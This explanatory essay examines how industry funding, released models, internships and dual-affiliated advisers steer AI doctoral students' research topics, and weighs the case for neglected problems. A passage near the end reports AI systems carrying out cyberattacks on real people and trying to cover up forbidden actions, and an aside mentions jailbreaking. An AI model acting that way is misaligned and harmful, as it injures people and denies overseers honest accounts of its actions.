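# How industry shapes what AI graduate students work on, and the case for neglected problems

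## How AI research came to be shared between universities and companies

Universities and companies do most of the research on artificial intelligence (AI). They hire from the same pool of people and often work on the same problems, and researchers disagree about whether academics should choose different ones. In February 2020 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, held a debate on the question at its annual conference in New York. According to *Watch the panel discussions and invited talks from #AAAI20* (Smith, 2020), the motion was that academics in AI should concentrate on "research problems that are not of immediate interest to industry".

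For the 2020 debate, AAAI promised "luminaries from both industry and academia", with Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia as moderator. Leyton-Brown had also moderated the previous year's debate, on a different subject, in which teams of two argued each side as forcefully as they could, whatever their real views, before looking for a middle ground. In tweets that AIhub collected, Leyton-Brown asked the audience to vote on the 2020 motion before and after the debate. The sample was small and the event was light-hearted, so the vote is a poor guide to what the field believes.

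Companies may want a problem solved this year, in ten years or never, so an academic who avoids only problems of "immediate" interest to them can still do work that ends up in products. Company-valued problems are those on which companies already spend staff and money, while neglected problems get little work relative to the value of solving them. If no company is working on a problem, that is at best a clue that it deserves more work, since companies may ignore it because solving it would do nobody much good. A problem that companies do fund can still be neglected if far too few people work on it.

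The motion was awkward for many people at the conference because they worked for both universities and companies. The day before, AAAI had hosted the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the closest thing computing has to a Nobel Prize, which recognized their work on neural networks. Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton held posts at Google and the University of Toronto, and Yann LeCun at Facebook and New York University. Another speaker, David Cox, directed a laboratory that IBM ran jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had committed to fund with $240 million over ten years.

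People had already been arguing about such arrangements. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, warned that industrial labs do more than research: "They're also accountable to the corporation." (An industrial lab is a research group inside a company, whether or not it publishes its work.) Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor, had joined Facebook's lab that year and spent most of the week there while still advising Berkeley students. He told Axios that he felt no guilt about it because he had paid his "dues to academia", and that researchers at the lab were free to set their own agendas.

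Both could be right, because a company can leave each researcher free to choose what to work on while it decides whom to hire, how many machines to buy and which groups to keep. A panel of academics and industry researchers discussed the last of these decisions in *SQ8. What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years. Writing after a controversy at Google over AI ethics research in early 2021, the panel observed that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its near-term business interests.

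There was another reason to take the motion seriously in 2020. Two months earlier, Kahn (2019) had suggested in *Fortune* that a brief alignment of academic and business interests might be ending, with companies continuing to refine narrow, data-hungry algorithms while the research community turned to software that learns more as people do. Following the motion would then have been easy for academics, since their own curiosity would have led them away from what companies wanted. Instead, many researchers most wanted to understand the systems that companies most wanted to sell. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel behind the third AI100 report credits the chief advances in generative AI of the past five years to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and processing power.

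### How a doctoral student comes to a topic

A doctorate in AI takes around five years in North America and often less in Europe. The student joins the group of an adviser, a professor who supervises the work and, in North America, often pays the student's stipend from research grants. Few students arrive with a finished topic. They commonly start on part of an existing group project, publish it, and gradually move toward their own questions. The adviser's interests, the terms of the grant and the available computing hardware all limit their options. Over the years, the student develops a research agenda, the set of problems that a person or group chooses to pursue, and the thesis usually combines several papers from it.

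In AI, students build their reputations mostly through conference papers. Researchers submit a full article, reviewers who do not know the authors' names judge it, and if it is accepted, the researchers present it at the meeting. Journals publish more AI articles overall, about 124,000 in 2024 against 62,000 conference papers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field. But much of the prestige in machine learning lies with a handful of conferences. The largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), drew some 26,000 people in 2025.

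Companies also recruit at conferences. In a tweet from the 2020 AAAI meeting, collected by AIhub, Microsoft Research invited everybody to its booth to learn about job openings.

Students also spend a few months inside companies as interns, usually supervised by an industrial lab's staff and working with the company's data and machines. The AI100 panel favored internships because they give students practical experience with applied research questions and can start a career early. It also hoped that companies might take over some of the training that universities were struggling to staff. A good internship can also lead to a conference paper that carries both the company's and the university's names, so some papers counted as "industry" papers are partly the work of doctoral students.

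### The shift after 2012

Industrial labs are older than the present boom. According to the biography AAAI printed for the 2020 meeting, LeCun went from a postdoctoral post in Toronto to AT&T Bell Laboratories, headed a research department at AT&T from 1996, and became a New York University professor only in 2003. Until about that time, universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly, according to *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's Sloan School of Management. Academics leaned toward basic research and teaching, and companies toward applied research and products they could sell.

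Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, upset this arrangement. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a prominent image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and interest in deep learning then exploded, according to an article on the site of the Michael Dukakis Institute. AlexNet came from Hinton's university group in Toronto, but the method favoured whoever had the most data and the most compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Companies accumulate data just by serving their customers, and they could afford the chips.

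Academics can drift away from important problems even without commercial pressure. In 2012, the year of AlexNet's win, companies had not yet come to dominate the field, but the NASA computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff was already complaining in *Machine Learning that Matters* that much machine-learning research had lost its connection to problems important to science and society.

After 2012, AI researchers moved quickly from universities to companies. LeCun became Facebook's director of AI research in late 2013 and kept a part-time post at New York University. The AI100 panel cites a count of 131 AI professors who left for industry, including start-ups, between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 who reduced their academic roles to work in industry.

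The best-known measurement of the shift is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Eastwood summarises. Ahmed and colleagues separated the inputs to AI research (data, people and compute) from its outputs. They found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006 and that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. However, Stark Insider (2026), drawing on the latest AI Index, reports that recent North American graduates are heading into academia instead.

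They used the number of parameters in a model, the numerical values it learns in training, as a stand-in for compute. By that measure, industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academia's. The figure is rough, because two models of the same size can take very different amounts of compute if one trains on far more data, and a few very large models can pull up an average. Still, the gap would be large even if the figure were off by a good deal. The underlying gap in compute between industrial labs and most universities is usually called the compute divide.

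Companies also built 96% of the largest models. On benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models by score, companies working alone or with universities held the lead 91% of the time. Ahmed argued that if the benchmarks that count are industry's, younger academics are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently. Money helps explain industry's dominance. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI research. Google had spent as much in 2019 on a single subsidiary, the AI lab DeepMind.

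The change in published papers was milder, and its size depends on how papers are counted. The share with at least one industry co-author nearly doubled between 2000 and 2020. The AI100 panel put industry's share of 2020 NeurIPS papers at 21%, using a count that splits each paper equally among its authors and then adds up the fractions by employer. A chart on the same page instead counts every paper with at least one author from a Fortune Global 500 company, which puts the share at such conferences at nearly a third. The panel compared its 21% with an earlier 9.5%, but the comparison is unreliable because the panel's text dates the earlier figure to 2005 and its footnote dates it to 2015.

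The old division of labour, in which universities do the basic science and companies develop the products, has continued in medicine. Thompson's example is that academics can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. Thompson told Eastwood that AI work can't be divided as neatly, because a new capability for a system like ChatGPT has to be added to the whole existing model, which the company owns and which few universities could afford to rebuild. The ChatGPT example fits large language models better than AI as a whole, since plenty of AI research involves no giant model.

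Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged industry's contributions to academic research, pointing out that many academics build their models with PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Meta (then Facebook) and Google developed and gave away. They wanted universities to have enough capacity for AI work in the public interest, such as checking a commercial model for fairness, but did not ask for universities to do a fixed share of the research. The AI100 panel feared that research was becoming more applied and less free to deal with matters that companies would rather avoid, but it also thought that industry's presence might speed up the search for solutions to real-world problems.

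### The balance now

Universities now produce almost no leading models on their own. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025 in the Stanford HAI survey, 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities together, two from other bodies and one from academia. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the two most productive universities, have produced 26 each.

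The research organisation Epoch AI selects the models behind these numbers by hand. It includes a model if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or gathered many citations. A small model that a student built to test an idea would rarely qualify. The figures therefore describe the top of the field, where there are few companies either. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 models. Smith reports that the 2026 AI100 panel likewise describes frontier development as concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors.

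Nobody can properly update the 29-fold comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models. But many developers still release open-weight models, whose trained parameters academics and anyone else can download and study.

The pattern is nearly reversed for publications. Among AI publications in 2024 whose authors' affiliations are known, academia produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and non-profit organisations 4.6%. Industry's share was higher in the United States (about a quarter) and China (18%). These totals include both landmark papers and papers that hardly anyone reads, so they are weak evidence of who sets the direction of the field.

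Each year Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most-cited AI publications, and academia has supplied the most in every year since 2021. Industry's count fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That count must leave out papers that companies wrote jointly with others, because Google alone had its name on seven of the 2024 papers. The drop therefore may not mean that universities have regained ground. Companies may be publishing less of their best research or publishing more of it with academics, and these counts cannot be used to tell which.

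## How companies' interests reach a student's choice of problem

Companies' interests reach doctoral students through research money, released models and code, internships and jobs, citations, and advisers who also work for a company. A grant or an adviser's second job involves an agreement between the company and a university or professor, but a company that releases a model may never learn which students built on it.

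### Research money

The clearest case is a fellowship tied to a subject. When Facebook AI Research (FAIR, 2018) announced a round of academic hiring, it also promised to support PhD students who would either collaborate with its researchers or work under their own professors "on topics of interest to FAIR". In Paris, it had recently increased its doctoral students from 15 to 40 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which the state subsidises companies that employ doctoral students.

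A company fellowship offers a student a stipend, good hardware and a range of acceptable subjects. It may not change anybody's mind, because students who already want to work on image recognition will apply for image-recognition money, and the company may just be picking among them. But its choice still affects which students can afford to carry on with their own ideas.

Gifts to professors come with fewer conditions. Princeton's *Industry's Influence on Academia* (2020), the notes of a discussion among computer scientists, explains that professors like gifts because they can spend them on any legitimate research expense and the university takes a smaller cut than it does from a grant. Some gifts have no conditions. More often, the professor writes a proposal and gets the gift to pursue it, so the professor has to guess what the company would like before any money arrives. The student may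 see only an opening on a project that already has funding.

Company funding varies a lot by area. At Princeton, networking and other applied groups drew more company support, while theorists relied more on foundations. The speaker estimated that 85% of funding came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US public funder of computer science. That share ought to leave plenty of room for problems that companies ignore. However, the NSF also runs joint programmes in which a company supplies the money and chooses the focus area and the NSF reviews the proposals, so a student whose grant passed an ordinary scientific review may still be working within a subject that a company chose.

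Public funders can push in the same direction even when they spend only their own money. Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), 30 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They recruited them from university research networks that described their work as AI. In the interviews, held between May 2022 and March 2023, they asked about research goals, careers and funding, then sorted the answers by theme.

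Interviewees described funders and universities that rewarded "impactful" research, which in practice meant applied work with partners outside the university. A researcher's promotion, or a whole network's funding, could depend on the researcher's ability to broker such partnerships. Insecure jobs added to the pressure, since academics who expected to move between universities and companies needed to keep contacts in both.

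Some academics adjusted their research agendas to suit funders and companies. One scholar in the humanities and social sciences told the interviewers that they would have done more traditional work if free to choose, but had made "a pragmatic choice" to build an agenda "that could get funded". Another described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as AI ethics specialists because large companies were asking for AI ethicists while funders were withdrawing from the humanities.

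Others quietly resisted. They argued against narrow definitions of AI that would have excluded their work, and they described their existing research in terms that made it look closer to what industry wanted. This is a sensible way to protect a research agenda, but it makes industry's influence hard to measure from outside. An analyst who counts keywords in abstracts could conclude that a field is moving toward problems companies value when some researchers have only changed their wording. Several interviewees depended on industry's interest and had the opposite worry, that hype about AI would raise expectations nobody could meet and companies would then leave.

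Berman and colleagues also noticed that many interviewees wanted their algorithms, models and datasets to "scale" and to work across many fields. They interpret this as the commercial logic of technology firms, which make money from platforms that serve many places at once. That interpretation is less convincing than the rest of the study, because scientists wanted general results long before software platforms existed, and it is hard to tell the two motives apart in an interview.

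The study shows that these adjustments happen, but it doesn't count how many of the 90 interviewees made them, and academics who had refused the AI label altogether were unlikely to be in the sample. The interviewees also were not students. A student usually encounters the adjusted agenda as the adviser's list of funded projects, and may not know what the adviser would have preferred to work on.

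### What sponsorship does in other sciences

Researchers studied company sponsorship in other fields well before the AI boom. One of the more careful studies, *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2013), uses a survey from 2000 of professors who headed science and engineering groups at German universities. The professors rated how much various sources had shaped their research agendas over the previous three years. The study covers the 663 groups with complete records and matches the professors to their publications and patents from before and after the survey.

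Industry supplied 8.7% of the average group's budget. About 29% of professors rated large firms as a highly relevant source of ideas, compared with 59% for conferences and 52% for academic journals. Groups that got a larger share of their budget from industry were more likely to take ideas from large firms. Professors who took ideas from large firms published fewer papers in the following years, up to 2007, and averaged fewer citations per paper.

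Professors who took ideas from small and medium-sized firms showed no such drop, and they patented more. Hottenrott and Lawson suggest, drawing on earlier work, that some smaller firms have longer horizons and want research closer to what the professor was already doing. If so, "industry funding" is too broad a category, because it matters who the sponsor is and what it wants. Public grants were also associated, though much more weakly, with ideas from large firms, perhaps because some grants paid for partnerships with companies. That explanation would fit what academics told Berman and colleagues two decades later.

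None of this proves that the money changed the research, because a professor who finds industrial problems interesting will both seek industrial money and take industrial ideas. Hottenrott and Lawson controlled for past publications, group size and the professor's experience, but nobody can fully control for a professor's interests. The citation penalty also may not carry over to AI. A German engineer who worked on a manufacturer's problem in 1999 may have been moving away from what other academics read, while an AI researcher who works on large language models is working on a topic that a great many academics read about.

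In a 1996 study, David Blumenthal and colleagues asked life sciences faculty whether commercial considerations had affected their choice of research topic. According to UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*, faculty with research ties to industry were twice as likely as others to say yes. This may still be a small minority of those with ties, and the answers depend on professors recognising and admitting the influence.

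A sponsor can also restrict what a student may say about a topic without changing the topic itself. Behrens and Gray (2001) examined this question of academic freedom for graduate students in *Unintended consequences of cooperative research*. In another survey that Blumenthal led, a little over a third of respondents had industry support, 20% directly and 15% through the faculty they worked with. At least 12% felt constraints on discussing their work with colleagues, according to The Scientist's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined*. This was a real burden for those people, though most respondents reported no such constraint.

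### Released models: the case of DeepSeek-R1

A company can also draw students to a problem by making it cheap to work on. A clear recent example began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several attempts. A program checks each attempt's final answer and rewards the attempt if the answer is correct. Training then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

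DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right, with a right answer earning 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a right attempt scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time, but it doesn't need people to grade the answers, which suits a university group with little money.

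*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek described this algorithm and its rule-based rewards but withheld the training data and many of the settings. DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on some 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, but did not release the examples. This was close to an ideal project for a student because it offered a published result to aim at, a partial description of the method, and an obvious gap to fill.

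Other groups began reproducing the work almost at once. Open R1, a reproduction by the company Hugging Face, dates from January 2025, according to the reference list of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a later paper on the training method. By May, there was enough replication work for Zhang and colleagues to write a survey, which compares eight datasets that other groups had built to teach models to reason.

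Most of these groups made their training material by collecting questions from existing sources, having R1 write out solutions, and discarding those that failed a check. They then trained another model to imitate the remaining solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This training minimises the average of −log π(c | q), where π(c | q) is the probability the model assigns to the worked solution c given the question q. The model becomes better at producing solutions like R1's without having to discover them.

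The amount of data could vary widely. The largest of the eight sets had 1.4 million examples. The s1K project cut 59,000 questions to 1,000 so that training would need minimal resources, and another project, LIMO, used 817. Hugging Face trained a better model on 94,000 problems selected from its collection of 220,000 than on the full collection, perhaps because the rest included easier questions.

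On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, DeepSeek's smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. Two replications at the same size, AM and Light-R1, scored 72.7% and 73.0%. LIMO scored 57.1% with its tiny dataset. The exam has only thirty questions a year, so a difference of less than half a point is not meaningful. Outsiders had therefore matched the published result without DeepSeek's data.

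The evidence from another common test, MATH500, is weaker. The Light-R1 team reported that test questions had leaked into several of the training sets, including those from Hugging Face, OpenThoughts and Bespoke Labs. A model trained on those questions may score well without reasoning any better. Of the projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported proper checks for this problem. Many of the training sets also took questions from the same collection, NuminaMath, so the replications were less independent than they might appear.

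The release also influenced the kind of question people asked. All eight datasets contained mathematics, four contained programming, and only one included tasks outside reasoning, such as writing. A practical reason is that a program can compare a number with the correct answer or run code against tests, while nobody has an equally easy way to check an essay or legal advice. A student who wanted to study reasoning in 2025 could start on mathematics within days, but one who preferred open-ended questions first had to work out how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

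Companies as well as academics followed R1, including Hugging Face and Bespoke Labs. Ten of the survey's eleven authors listed the private lab MiroMind as an affiliation, and four of those ten also listed a university. A list of prominent projects also doesn't show how many doctoral students changed their topics, and some of these researchers would surely have worked on reasoning without R1, since OpenAI had already shown what such models could do. But outsiders could not download OpenAI's model and study it. R1 gave them a free source of worked solutions, which probably explains a good part of the rush.

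Some of the effort went into rediscovering facts that DeepSeek already had. Doing this only to match a score is a poor use of a student's time, but it is a better use if the work produces open data that others can examine or tests whether the company's explanation is right. Later researchers did turn to such tests. *Rate or Fate?* cites one paper that examines whether reinforcement learning really gives a model reasoning ability beyond what it had before, another that argues the method encourages correct reasoning in models that have had no such training, and a third that tries to do without outside rewards. The disagreement is about whether the training teaches the model something new or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

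Anyone can now join that argument for very little money. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) reports computing costs of $3.25 for a pilot and $5.44 for the full run on one rented Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the cost of building the model they started from. Still, a student can run a nine-dollar experiment without applying for a grant. If nobody has released a model, a dataset or an automatic checker for a problem, a comparable project could take a student a year to set up.

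### Internships and jobs

Internships let companies influence students more personally. A Google spokesman told Metz (2019) that the company hosted dozens of PhD students and thousands of interns every year, and had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005. Google was responding to the charge that technology companies were plundering universities. Its figures don't separate AI from other fields, but they give an idea of how many young researchers pass through one company.

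During an internship, the host company normally sets the project, or at least the range of projects, and after a good summer the student may want to continue the same work in the thesis. The larger effect may come before the internship, because a student who hopes for a place at a particular lab has a reason to publish on that lab's problems. This anticipation is plausible but hard to observe, since the student may never mention it to an adviser and the company doesn't have to do anything to encourage it.

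Advisers can protect students from bad placements. The Princeton speaker would not send students to work with strangers or with people who didn't publish, and gave the bad example of a student who had to spend a year at a company without knowing the project in advance. Several companies made the decision easier by publishing regularly at conferences, and many of their staff were former professors or graduate students who understood what a doctorate requires. This protection depends on having an adviser with good contacts.

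In parts of Europe, a company may be involved in a student's doctorate from the start. Finland has committed €255 million to 1,000 new doctoral posts that involve universities, research institutes and businesses. Portugal's science foundation offers scholarships under which students spend at least twelve months outside academia. Both examples come from a report by the European University Association's Council for Doctoral Education, described in Times Higher Education's *Academic-industry PhD students ‘face conflicting priorities’* (2026).

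The report warns that students can end up "caught between academic requirements and workplace demands". A doctorate needs a stable commitment over several years, while an industry partner's priorities may change within months. Often a single professor manages the relationship, and the partnership dissolves when that professor leaves. The student then has half a thesis on a problem that mattered mainly to a company that is no longer involved. The harm here comes from the company losing interest, which is not the danger critics of industry usually have in mind.

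The report covers all subjects, and the outside partners it considers include charities and public bodies as well as companies. The European University Association based it on contributions from 22 universities in 13 countries, a survey of partners, and accounts from doctoral candidates. These sources are good evidence of the kinds of trouble that arise, but not of how many AI students run into them. The report recommends modest remedies, which are to write down everyone's expectations at the start and to plan for the key contact's departure. CESAER's *Industrial doctorates strengthen Europe’s research–industry talent pipelines*, which argues for such programmes, also calls for clear rules on publication and intellectual property. Students would benefit from seeing those rules before choosing a topic, because a company that can delay publication can also delay a thesis made up of papers.

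### Citations and reviewers

Even students with no company contacts can see which papers get attention and draw conclusions. In *Dear researchers*, a column for software-engineering researchers, Henley (2026) reports being cited at "a far, far higher rate" for co-authored papers on AI than for other work. Henley teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and has worked on AI in both academia and industry.

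Henley gives no figure, and one person's publications would be a small sample. The growth of the field could also explain the difference in citations. By Henley's account, submissions to AAAI's conference rose from 9,000 in 2022 to 29,000 for the 2026 meeting. Each new AI paper cites older ones, so a paper in a fast-growing area can collect more citations than an equally good paper elsewhere because more people are writing. Whatever the cause, the prospect of more citations is still tempting to a student who will soon be looking for a job.

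The column also lists other pressures toward AI research. Funding agencies ask for AI proposals, conferences add AI topics to their calls for papers, and universities advertise posts for AI researchers. At the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering, a third of the research-track papers and two-thirds of the industry-track papers involved AI. An earlier study of the field's trends from 1992 to 2016 did not rank AI among the ten most popular topics.

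Henley documents the pull of AI on a neighbouring field, which is not quite the same as the pull of company-valued problems within AI. Companies and academics could both be responding to a real scientific advance. The gap between the two tracks may point to industry influence, since the people closest to industry had moved furthest, but anybody would expect an industry track to feature topics companies care about.

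Reviewers could strengthen the effect. As a field grows, its conferences need more reviewers, many of whom will work on the popular problems. They know the standard benchmarks and may ask for them out of habit. A student with an unusual problem then has to justify the problem as well as the solution, in the same number of pages. However, this is an argument about how reviewing probably works. Henley complains about calls for papers and citation rates, but doesn't show that reviewers mark down work on neglected problems.

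### Advisers with two employers

By 2018 Facebook was hiring professors without asking them to leave their universities, an arrangement it called dual affiliation. LeCun, Rob Fergus at New York University, Joelle Pineau at McGill, and others in Atlanta, Montreal, London and Tel Aviv divided their time this way. LeCun spent 80% of his week at Facebook, according to Axios.

Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists argued that year in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the practice harmed students and held back research and innovation. An adviser who spends four days a week at a company has one day for everything else, and will find it easiest to supervise work that overlaps with the company job. This can steer students toward such work even if the adviser puts no pressure on them.

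Facebook defended the arrangement as a way to keep professors in universities they might otherwise have left. Facebook AI Research said that they continued to teach, publish and advise, and that its payments to their universities saved them time on fundraising. According to GeekWire, LeCun told reporters that the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. Jitendra Malik of Facebook's lab added that its researchers could publish results that reflected badly on the company.

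These claims answer the charge that the company was censoring research or emptying departments. They don't really answer the concern about students, because an adviser who is free to publish anything can still have very little time for them. Oren Etzioni's compromise, an even split between company and university, at least addressed the shortage of time. The critics Axios interviewed would have preferred companies to pay for more professorships, fellowships and grants. That would give students more of their adviser's attention, but it would also bring back the question of who picks the topics the money pays for.

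If universities banned such posts, some professors would stay, but others would join companies full-time and take on no students. Yue (2023) studies AI researchers with two affiliations and explains why the effect on research could go either way. Companies may steer people toward applied problems with less scientific value, but they also provide data, engineers and technical problems that academics would never otherwise come across. The same adviser may give a student an excellent dataset but less choice about what to do with it.

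Princeton let some of its computer scientists also work for Google and Samsung, under certain conditions. The company job had to be nearby, produce open research and bring some benefit to the university, especially access to data for its students. It could run for at most three years before the university considered a renewal. Some colleagues still worried that a Google lab in town would make even professors with no connection to it look less independent when they criticised Google's competitors.

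Google had also offered to advise Princeton's PhD students and fund their research, arguing that the department could then admit more of them. The speaker found the resources attractive but thought the offer went too far because every student should have an adviser at Princeton.

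## The view that academics should choose problems companies neglect

Companies' money, models and jobs draw students toward problems that companies value, but some senior researchers advise students to choose problems that companies neglect. Togelius and Yannakakis, tenured professors who study AI for video games, give one of the fuller versions of this advice in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023). They write that an academic whose topic is taken up by DeepMind or OpenAI feels like the owner of a small-town general store when Walmart opens next door.

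### Why a student might look elsewhere

The most common argument is about marginal value, or how much one more researcher adds to the expected results on a problem. If a company has three hundred people on a problem, a student who also works on it will often find something that one of them would have found a few months later. If only five people are working on a problem, the same student might find something that no one else would have found for years.

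The gap in resources strengthens this argument. Togelius and Yannakakis describe an OpenAI experiment in which a program learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft. It ran for nine days on 720 data-centre chips and cost, by their estimate, a few hundred thousand dollars. A professor who had raised $50,000 for computing could not have paid for that one run, and large experiments seldom work the first time. More money wouldn't entirely fix this, because a large project needs many people to spend months or years on a paper with only one first author, and each doctoral student needs several first-author papers to get a job. These limits apply to building very large systems, but some research on language models is inexpensive, such as the reinforcement-learning experiment that cost about nine dollars in 2026.

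Universities can also wait longer for results. Togelius and Yannakakis argue that researchers in large industrial labs have an incentive to try things that will probably work, because failures cost money. In a university the stakes are lower, and a failed experiment can still teach people something. But the freedom to wait belongs mostly to tenured professors, since students have to graduate. Grants don't help much either, because in Togelius and Yannakakis's view the system rewards "safe and incremental research on popular topics". They want universities to reward trying and failing, and to stop making grants a condition of hiring and promotion.

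Some research has public value but is hard for a company to charge for, such as a check on whether a rival's model treats people fairly, or a tool for people who have no money. Companies also avoid some research because it would look bad. Togelius once helped build a writing aid that assumed its user wrote like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd political satire and gay erotica. The project examined the "neutral English" that ordinary writing aids assume. Togelius and Yannakakis guess that Amazon or Google would not have cleared it for publication.

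Finally, a field needs alternatives in case its main approach stalls. If nearly everybody works on language models and progress stops, few people will know how to do anything else. Someone can accept this and still expect language models to keep improving, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. The argument supports having some people work on other approaches, but it doesn't establish how many.

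These arguments can lead academics to different problems. A fairness check on a commercial model may benefit the public even if nobody would pay for it, but it doesn't give the field an alternative to language models. A better kind of model would, but companies would pay a great deal for one that worked.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money or effort does the most good, have a standard way to compare problems. They consider how much it would be worth to solve the problem (importance), how far extra effort would get (tractability), and how little effort the problem receives now (neglectedness). In one common version, the three multiply:

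value of one more researcher = value of a full solution × share of the problem solved per 1% of extra effort × percentage by which one person raises the effort

Suppose 500 people work on problem A. Solving it would be worth 100 points, and each 1% of extra effort solves 0.1% of it. One more person raises the effort by 0.2%, which is worth 100 × 0.1% × 0.2, or 0.02 points. Solving problem B would be worth 20 points, and each 1% of extra effort solves 0.05% of it. But only ten people work on B, so one more raises the effort by 10%, which is worth 20 × 0.05% × 10, or 0.1 points. A student would do five times as much good by joining B, even though B is less important and harder.

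The main objection to this view is that a problem may be neglected because it is unimportant or intractable. Suppose B has only ten researchers because dozens of others tried it and got nowhere, and one more person would solve only 0.01% of it, half as much as on A. A student who looked only at the number of researchers could not tell this version of B from the promising one.

I think the objection is right that when few people work on a problem, this is usually evidence that it scores lower on the other two factors. How strong that evidence is depends on why people stay away.

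Companies may neglect a problem because nobody can sell the answer or because finding it would take fifteen years, and neither reason is much evidence about the problem's merit. It is strong evidence against the problem if able people worked on it for a decade and left. A student can often learn which of these happened by asking someone who used to work on the problem.

### LeCun's advice to students

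Yann LeCun has given the best-known version of this advice. In May 2024, while chief AI scientist at Meta, he told young developers at the VivaTech fair in Paris not to work on large language models. VentureBeat reported him saying that these models were in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table". The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reports that he gave students the same advice in writing, adding that big companies were already putting in enough effort. He repeated it at Brown University in April 2026 with a slide that read "IF YOU ARE INTERESTED IN HUMAN-LEVEL AI, DON'T WORK ON LLMs", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026).

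The advice combines the claim that students can add nothing to language models with the claim that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Either could be true without the other. For example, students might have plenty to discover about language models even if the technology never reaches human level. The 2026 slide makes only the second claim, and it contains no advice for a student who wants to make language models safer or cheaper.

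People immediately disputed the claim about students. VentureBeat collected replies saying the applications were "barely tapped" and that much remained to learn about prompting and about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. In 2025, outside groups matched the mathematics score of one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models without DeepSeek's data. Taken literally, then, the claim is false. It is easier to defend if it means a student will not build a better general-purpose language model than the large companies.

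LeCun's claim about the technology now looks partly wrong. In 2024 he said that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", lack persistent memory, do not understand the physical world and cannot plan hierarchically, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey also describes AI systems that carried out cyberattacks on real people and computers, and others that tried to cover up forbidden actions. It is hard to explain how a system with no ability to reason or plan could do these things. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside language models, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's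 interpretability team published in December 2025.

None of this tests LeCun's claim at Brown that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", because a model that can break into a computer may still be unable to load a dishwasher. Calling language models a "dead end" is a stronger claim than calling them bad at physical tasks, because it means that no extension of the approach will fix the weakness. In *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a May episode of the Unsupervised Learning podcast, LeCun predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027.

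LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including what its own actions will cause. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what is missing or comes next. Training reduces the gap between the predicted summary and the real one. The model therefore doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree to learn that a ball will fall. To plan, such a system can predict the results of several possible actions and choose the action whose result is closest to its goal.

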